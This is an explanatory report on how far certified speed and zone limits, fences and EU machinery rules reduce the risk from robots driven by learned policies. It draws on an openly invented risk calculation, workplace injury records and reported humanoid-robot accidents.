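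Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine must assess its conformity again. An unforeseen change qualifies only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and also calls for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Suppose an update leads a robot to start picking up knives, and its owner responds by locking the knives away. The update probably does not qualify, because locking up the knives requires no change to the safety control system and no measures to keep the robot stable or strong.

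Under the preamble, the person making the change also does not have to repeat tests on other machines in the same assembly that the change does not affect. Skipping tests is less safe within a neural network, because further training on one task can alter performance on another. Testing 20 hazards 300 times each, enough to show failure rates below 1% if no trial fails, would occupy one robot for 100 hours at a minute per trial. That is practical if updates come every few months but a heavy burden if they come every week.

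Reassessment is worthwhile because it can catch a policy that has become worse at a known task. But testers can only repeat tests for hazards they have thought of, so others may remain untested.

#### Treating the policy as untrusted

An integrator can also assume that the policy might send any command at any time, and so assess the risks without predicting what the policy will do. Protection then has to come from things the policy cannot change, such as certified limits, fences, interlocks, the gripper's strength, and the objects within reach.

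This approach suits a fenced cell well. A fence that can stop the heaviest part at the arm's top speed will stop it whether the cause is a strange output from a neural network or a programmer's typing error. An interlock that cuts power to a laser when a door opens also works in both cases.

Near people, the same assumption means the arm would have to move very slowly wherever the worst possible command might press the sharpest object in the room against a trapped hand. If the bleach and the kettle are both within reach, no speed is low enough to be safe, so the integrator has to return to restricting the objects.

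Treating the policy as untrusted and limiting what it can reach are therefore best used together. In a factory with a fixed set of parts, they can make a risk assessment valid again without anyone having to explain the neural network. A home robot has no fixed set of objects because it may handle whatever it finds, so its manufacturer has to rely at least partly on the policy to choose safe actions.

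### Homes and public places

Other standards cover some of the robots that ISO 10218 leaves out. ISO 13482, from 2014, applies to personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, and its revision covers service robots more generally. The 2014 edition has a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions, which is closer to a rule on task errors than anything in Annex ZA. A manufacturer can reduce that risk by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the effects of a wrong one. In North America, UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots.

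Unlike a fixed arm, many humanoids must keep moving to stay upright. If a protective stop cuts power to the legs, the robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 m releases about 410 J. That is over three times the energy at which death is possible according to the Norwegian offshore guidance, although a toppling robot may spread the blow over a larger area than a falling tool. ISO has a project, ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance.

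The Machinery Regulation may not apply to every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's separate rules for electrical or radio equipment, and the preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. It is debatable whether a humanoid that does housework counts as a household appliance. If the Regulation does apply, the manufacturer should, according to the preamble, allow for consumers knowing less about machinery than professionals do.

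### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. An amendment in July 2026 changed how the Regulation treats AI but did not change that date.

Its section on moving parts mentions psychological stress as well as the risk of contact. Manufacturers must prevent both in a way that suits the situation, whether people only share a space with the machine or interact with it directly. The section gives no limit for stress and no way to test for it, and the experiments on how people react to robot arms are too small and varied to provide either. A manufacturer could reasonably make the arm slow down near people and signal before it moves, but would struggle to prove that this was enough.

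The Regulation also has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". Certified limits can enforce the movement space well, but not the task. The rule also depends on someone having defined the task, which is difficult for a general-purpose robot. Where relevant, these machines must communicate their planned actions to operators in a way the operators can understand. This requirement resembles legibility, but a robot whose policy plans only a second ahead has little to communicate.

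The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether these rules cover an ordinary learned policy. A policy that keeps learning in the customer's kitchen seems to qualify. One that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes does not evolve by itself, though its behaviour in a new room may be just as hard to predict.

Outside assessment is compulsory in fewer cases. The European Parliament's summary lists safety components that ensure safety functions and whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A policy that only moves cups would not need an outside assessor on this ground. A learned system that detects people and stops the arm might need one if it counts as self-evolving. The same applies to an object-aware check that the manufacturer relies on as a safety function.

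The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changes how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Regulation could therefore be in force for about 18 months without them. Its existing essential requirements apply in full during that time, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act until there are equivalents for machinery.

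The amendment also changes what the AI Act counts as a safety component. An AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience does not qualify, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety does. A policy that serves coffee is a convenience, but its failure could scald someone, so a manufacturer could not rule it out as a safety component just by describing the robot as a convenience. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs outside assessment for health and safety reasons. Many learned policies could therefore remain outside the high-risk category, though the general rules on falling objects, edges and heat would still apply to the machines they control.

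## How much of a learned policy's risk the limits remove

A manufacturer that relies on certified limits needs to know how much risk remains, because other measures must address it. No published study seems to have measured this for a robot running a learned policy, but injury records help answer parts of the question.

### The calculation

Divide the possible harms into classes. Let s be a class's share of the original risk, meaning the risk the robot would pose if someone switched off the limits and changed nothing else. Let f be the fraction of that class's risk that the limits remove. The share of the total risk that they remove is

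s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

The values of s add up to 1. Each is a share of the total risk rather than of the number of accidents, so one fractured skull can count for more than a hundred bruises.

The limits can lower a class's risk by making the dangerous event rarer (frequency), somebody less likely to be in the way (exposure), or the injury milder (severity). Suppose a speed limit halves the arm's speed, which cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, and a zone limit halves the time people spend within reach. If severity is proportional to energy, one eighth of the risk remains (a quarter times a half), and f is 0.875.

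The fractions in the table are invented. The evidence in earlier sections supports their order better than their values.

| Class | Frequency | Exposure | Severity | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt contact | Protective stops prevent some collisions | Zones keep the arm away from people | A slower arm has less energy | 0.9 |
| Sharp contact | Protective stops prevent some collisions | Orientation limits can turn a known tool away from people | Small effect, because edges cut at very low energies | 0.3 |
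| Drops | A slower arm is less likely to lose its load when it stops | A slower load flies less far | Small effect, unless a zone limits lift height | 0.1 |
| Task errors | No effect | Almost no effect | No effect | 0 |
| Human reactions | Slower motion startles people somewhat less often | Zones can keep the arm at a distance | Almost no effect | 0.2 |

### Two invented cases

In the first case, a robot arm in a factory moves heavy, blunt parts. In the second, an arm in a home kitchen handles knives, pans and bottles among the people who live there. The risk shares are invented too.

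| Class | f | Factory share | Removed in factory | Kitchen share | Removed in kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt contact | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.30 | 0.270 |
| Sharp contact | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| Drops | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Task errors | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Human reactions | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.749 | 1.00 | 0.365 |

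The same limits remove about 75% of the risk in the factory and 37% in the kitchen. Both figures depend mainly on how much of the risk comes from blunt contact, which accounts for 96% of the reduction in the factory and 74% in the kitchen. If the limits prevented every blunt injury, they would still remove only 83% of the risk in the factory and 40% in the kitchen.

The next table changes one fraction at a time.

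| Change | Factory | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 37% |
| Blunt contact from 0.9 to 0.7 | 59% | 31% |
| Sharp contact from 0.3 to 0.6 | 76% | 43% |
| Drops from 0.1 to −0.2 | 72% | 32% |
| Task errors from 0 to 0.2 | 76% | 42% |
| Human reactions from 0.2 to 0.5 | 76% | 40% |

In the factory, only the fraction for blunt contact matters much, but in the kitchen several fractions matter about equally, so an assessor would have to study all of them. The negative fraction for drops means that the limits add more risk than they remove, for example because protective stops often shake loads loose.

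The value of 0.9 for blunt contact, used in both places, is probably too high for the kitchen. A zone can't keep the arm away from people cooking beside it, so the limits have to reduce risk mainly by making contact less severe. If they only halve the speed, f is 0.75 and the kitchen total falls to 32%.

The result also depends on how fast the arm is assumed to run without the limits, because that speed affects the "original risk." Suppose the kitchen arm would otherwise run twice as fast as the invented shares assume, with four times the blunt-contact risk and no change in the other classes. The limits would then remove 62% of a larger total. The estimated reduction is therefore smaller when the baseline is a slow arm than when it is the same arm at full speed.

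The share of risk that the limits remove can also rise when they remove no more risk than before. If a better policy halves the kitchen's task errors, that share rises from 37% to 42% because there is less risk of other kinds.

This scheme has no separate class for heat, electrical and chemical hazards. If the limits did nothing about these hazards, and they made up a tenth of the kitchen's risk with the other shares reduced in proportion, the total share of risk removed would fall to 33%.

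### Injury records

Real records could replace the invented shares if they sorted injuries in the same way. The table gives the main ones.

| Record | Period | Cases | Causes or injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at work, US | 1992–2017 | 41 | 25 caught or crushed in running machinery, 6 transport incidents, 5 struck by an object or equipment, 5 other |
| Severe injuries at work, US | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | Stationary robots: mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots: mainly fractures of the legs and feet |
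| Compensation claims, Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 623 contact with objects and equipment, 222 overexertion, 114 falls, slips and trips, 93 harmful substances or environments, 24 other |
| Accidents that injured operators, Korea | 2009–2019 | 369 | 191 trapped or crushed, 134 collisions, 13 falls from a height, 12 flying objects, 19 other |

#### Deaths and severe injuries

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that in 32 of 41 cases, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. A fixed zone limit does not protect someone who is already in the zone, even though this seems to be the kind of accident that limits handle best. Many of the victims would have been inside the robot's permitted zone, as 24 of the reports mention maintenance.

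The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death in March 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, had the operator restart the equipment and watched two complete cycles. During the third, the worker went in beside one of the robots. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, where a probe pierced the skull. The robot seems to have been doing what it was programmed to do. The case is hard to classify because the arm delivered a blunt blow, but the sharp probe on the jig caused the fatal injury.

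*작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports a similar death at a Korean food factory in September 2026. Staff stopped a robotic installation during a palletising test, fixed a problem and told everyone to leave. They restarted it without noticing a man who was still tidying products on a pallet, and it crushed his upper body. He died four days later. Locking the restart until a sensor or a person confirms that the cell is empty is the better remedy, though slower motion might have given him more time to shout.

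The severe-injury figures come from *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*. Mobile robots caused 23 of the 77 accidents, and stationary robots caused 54. The study recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet, since a sensor designed to detect a whole person may miss a finger.

#### Counts and costs

The largest and newest record is from Ohio. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state's insurance claims for robot-related words and checked each description by hand. Each type of accident's share of the total depends heavily on whether claims are counted equally or weighted by cost. Contact with objects and equipment accounts for 58% of the claims but 41% of the cost, while falls, slips and trips account for 11% of the claims and 30% of the cost.

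Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, has little to do with the robot's policy. Excluding overexertion, contact makes up 73% of the claims and 57% of the cost. If all of that contact were blunt, and the limits removed 90% of the risk from it and none from other causes, they would remove 66% of the risk by number of claims and 51% by cost.

The second figure depends largely on a few severe cases. Six claims for permanent total disability account for about half of the $8.3 million total, while the median claim cost $532. One more or one fewer such disability claim would noticeably change the shares.

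Other details in the Ohio data suggest that the invented factory case overstates how much risk the limits remove. Open wounds were slightly more common than bruises, with 328 diagnoses to 304, so 5% may be too low for sharp contact, although a blunt crush can also split the skin. In 165 claims, the worker struck against something, which a slower robot does little to prevent. In 202, the robot had no power, so limits on its motion could not have helped.

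#### Accidents per robot

None of these records gives a rate. In Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, the company's technology officer, David Brandt, estimates one from German insurance data. He estimates that in 2020, accidents that kept someone off work for at least three days occurred at a rate of 0.00043 per industrial robot, or about one for every 2,300 robots. The rate had been falling by 6–7% a year. In 2018, robots were involved in 169 of 35,732 such accidents with stationary machinery, less than 0.5%.

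Brandt compares the 2020 figure with a US estimate of 8% a year for forklift trucks, which is 186 times as high. The two figures come from different countries and may define an accident differently. A forklift also has a driver and shares its routes with pedestrians, while most industrial arms operate with nobody in reach. Keeping people away from the arms therefore accounts for part of the difference.

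### Why these records transfer poorly

#### Programmed robots

A conventional robot repeats its path, so most accidents begin when a person does something unusual. In the Korean data, Lee and colleagues found that 43% of accidents happened during maintenance and 46% during operation, typically when someone was clearing an obstruction or checking products without stopping the robot properly. They traced 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour.

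A learned policy adds accidents that start with the robot, because it can reach for the wrong object or take an odd path even when everyone is following the rules. Accident records have no category for these. They would also miss most delayed harm, since a doctor who treats someone for drinking bleach has no reason to report it as a robot accident.

#### Fences and exposure

A worker who spends 35 hours a week beside the arm has 210 times the exposure of one who enters a fenced cell for ten minutes a week. Taking down the fence changes each class of harm by a different amount, so the old shares cannot simply be scaled up. Harm from drops could rise steeply, because nearly all drops used to happen in an empty cell, while crushing during maintenance may hardly change, because maintenance staff were already inside.

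The Ohio claims do not solve this problem, even though Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of them as collaborative. Their definition covers applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, and standards for collaborative arms appeared only in the second half of the period, so many of these workers were probably loading or repairing conventional robots. According to the claim descriptions, 336 claims involved a robot without a cage and 150 involved a robot with one. The descriptions of the other 590 did not make clear whether there was a cage.

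#### Accidents that safeguards prevented

Records contain only the injuries that existing safeguards failed to prevent, whereas the calculation needs shares of the risk before the limits apply. If limits that removed a fraction f were active, the number of accidents without them would have been

recorded accidents / (1 − f)

Trapping and collisions, the blunt-contact accidents, make up 325 of the 369 Korean accidents, or 88%. The published categories do not show which safeguards were working, so blunt contact's share without limits is unknown. If every robot involved had limits that prevented 90% of blunt-contact accidents, there would have been 3,250 of them without the limits, or about 99% of all accidents. If none of the robots had such limits, the share would be the 88% already recorded.

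Undercounting distorts the shares further. According to Suresh and colleagues, Ohio's state insurer does not cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and some injured workers never file a claim. Claim descriptions are at most three sentences long, and reviewers had to infer from them whether a robot was involved.

### Incidents with humanoid robots

Reports of accidents with humanoids are closer to the new conditions, because members of the public were often within the robot's reach. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, collects news of these accidents in a monitor with AI-generated summaries.

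Several of the victims were spectators. A Unitree humanoid doing martial arts at a museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). A dancing robot in a Shaanxi shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm and kept dancing. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes this to a failure to detect the child. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes another robot colliding with an elderly spectator in Chengdu. The AI Incident Database includes a report that a robot kicked a boy in the abdomen in June 2026, at a show in Xinjiang with no clear barriers. His mother said he was not seriously hurt.

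Robots have also hit or endangered engineers. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a Unitree G1 that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. In OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), a robot being tested thrashed about, knocked over the computer controlling it, and stopped only when its power was shut off completely. Robert Gruendel, former principal safety engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him for warning that its robots could fracture a skull. According to Futurism, he claims that one of the robots narrowly missed an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

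These cases all involve blunt contact or near misses, the hazards that limits address best. But a limit strict enough to make a kick harmless would make the show impossible. If a foot with an effective mass of 3 kg hits a 4.4 kg head at 3 m/s, the collision involves about 8 J, more than 70 times Axelent's figure of 0.11 J for the face. The foot would have to move at 0.35 m/s or slower to stay within that figure. A barrier would have protected the children without slowing the robot.

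The reports are little help in estimating how much of the risk in a kitchen the limits remove. Robots that dance and fight have little chance to cause harms such as spilling soup. A dance may also be a fixed routine, with learned software only keeping the robot upright. And a video of a robot slapping a child spreads more widely than news of a cut finger. Uneventful work gets even less attention, although OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026) notes that Figure's robots sorted more than 10,000 packages on a live stream with no reported harm.

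*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 events between people and humanoids into 12 types, none of which makes up more than 14% of the total. One hundred fit the classes used here: 64 of blunt contact (including 18 in which the robot fell onto someone), 19 of dropped or unstable loads, 9 involving tools and 8 startle reactions. The paper lists the other 26 by cause, such as a perception error or a power fault, so they could belong to any class.

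If the 100 events were equally severe, the invented values of f would mean that the limits remove 64% of the risk. But a speed limit does not stop a robot from toppling, and setting f to zero for the 18 falls lowers the figure to 48%, which is between the two invented cases.

A single accident can change such counts substantially. In December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, releasing concentrated capsaicin. This put 24 workers in hospital, and 30 more needed treatment on the spot, according to the case record in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI incidents. The machine caused this harm without having to touch any of them. The number of workers in hospital was about a quarter of the number of injuries in eight years of US severe-injury reports.

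### Limits and fences remove nearly all the risk

Industrial safety specialists tend to take this view, at least for factories. Layne concludes that the best way to prevent accidents with traditional robots is to respect the guarded area and to shut off and lock out the power during non-routine work. OSHA tells employers that operators should never have access to hazards while a robot is in automatic mode. The decline in Brandt's accident rate and the 51% drop in Ohio claims between 2001 and 2020 suggest that this approach works.

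The case for a fence does not depend on how the robot is programmed, because a mistake in an empty cell injures nobody. Suppose a fence removes 95% of the risk in every class of the factory case except task errors, since a badly assembled product can still cause harm after it leaves the cell. The fence and the limits together would then remove 96% of the original risk.

Together, the fence and the limits remove about 96% of the risk. The fence would remove 92% by itself, and the limits then roughly halve what is left, from 8% to 4%. The limits are worth having, but these figures support fences more strongly.

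Learned policies can work under such an arrangement. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot in a factory that stopped when something entered its workspace and slowed to 70% of its speed when something came within 0.3–0.6 m of the table. This happened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload materials. The protection was not certified, because the system was a research prototype that used a neural network to detect obstacles.

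Fences are weakest at protecting people who have a reason to go inside them. Most of the deaths in Layne's study involved maintenance, and robots that jam or drop things more will need people to go in more often. Fences also don't protect people from a robot that has been moved elsewhere. According to Manufacturing Dive, a lawsuit involving Tesla and FANUC concerns a robot that was in an area "not designated for such equipment".

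### Limits remove only a minor part in shared spaces

Researchers who study home robots are closer to this position, although they don't give a figure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that crushing a cup, reaching for where an object used to be and mixing incompatible cleaning agents have different causes and need different safeguards. A speed limit addresses part of the crushing hazard but does nothing to stop a robot from mixing the wrong cleaning agents.

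Ordinary household injuries are the best support for this view. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* draws its test scenarios from a US collection of hospital injury reports that grows by about 500,000 a year, and describes them as a "long tail" of physical risks. People burn, cut and poison themselves at home without anything moving faster than a hand. A robot that does the cooking and cleaning can cause many of the same injuries, even if its arm moves no faster than a person's.

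However, those reports are about people, and a robot would change the mix of hazards. It does not get tired or drunk, and it may refuse to climb a ladder. But its motor-driven arm can pin someone against a worktop, a hazard most kitchens lack. So far, the humanoid incidents in the news have mostly been blows and kicks. The claim that limits remove only a minor part of the risk also partly reflects their success, because the home robots people imagine are already slow and weak. If the arm were fast, strong and unlimited, blunt contact would probably be the main hazard even in a kitchen.

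### Limits hold whatever the policy does

The third view is about what an engineer can know, not how much risk the limits remove on average. An engineer can't list everything a learned policy will do after its next update, but can know that a working speed limit caps the arm's kinetic energy when it reaches a person, whatever the policy has misunderstood. The object-aware monitor prevented 37 of 43 staged hazards, but it offers no comparable guarantee for a new hazard.

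*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) separates a large network that interprets the scene from a small module that chooses the action, and makes only the module simple enough to verify mathematically. The paper's reason is that choosing which object to approach may take vision and language, but distance or position measurements are enough to tell whether moving forward would cause a collision.

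*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a humanoid directed by a language model. Software tracks the robot with ultrasonic beacons and enforces its workspace boundary independently of the model. The rules for slowing down and stopping near people are in the model's prompt, which it receives once at the start. If the model loses track of its instructions, the boundary still holds, but the robot may not slow down or stop near people.

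This independence is only partial for a walking robot. Brakes can stop a fixed arm regardless of what its policy outputs, but a walking robot needs its balancing policy to stop without falling. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that the robot's stopping time depends on that policy and on where the robot is in its stride. For a person approaching at the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, every extra 0.5 s of stopping time adds 0.8 m to the required distance between a light curtain and the hazard, not counting any distance the robot itself moves towards the curtain. An update to the balancing policy that lengthens the stopping time could therefore leave a correctly placed curtain too close to the hazard.

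The limits also do not cap the total risk. In the kitchen case, they leave 0.635 of the original risk. If an update tripled the task errors, the remaining risk would rise to 1.135 times the original, even with every limit working perfectly. This is more than the robot posed before the update with no limits at all.

### The facts in dispute

The first two views apply mostly to different places, one to workplaces where people can stay away from the robot and the other to homes where they can't. They conflict over places in between, such as a packing line where people and robots share a bench. There, how much risk the limits remove depends on how many hours people spend within the robot's reach and on what it is holding.

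A second disputed fact is how much of the injury, weighted by severity, comes from blunt contact when a capable robot does ordinary work among people. The share is 80% and 30% in the invented cases, and no existing record shows which is nearer for a given workplace. Twenty injuries would normally be enough to distinguish the two shares if every injury counted equally. Blunt contact would normally cause between 12 and 19 of them if its true share were 80%, and between 2 and 10 if it were 30%. Weighting by severity takes far more cases, as the six expensive claims in Ohio show.

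The third view depends on how much policies change between updates and on whether stopping is safe. A guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy would be worth less if a manufacturer could show that harmful errors stay rare from one version to the next. It is also worth less if stopping often drops a load or topples the robot.

Better accident reports would help with most of these questions. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, a post by US workplace-safety investigators, says a standard classification of robot injuries would make cases easier to find and monitor. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. For robots with learned policies, a report would also need the policy version, the instruction the robot was following, what the gripper held, which limits were active and whether the arm was moving when the person was hurt.
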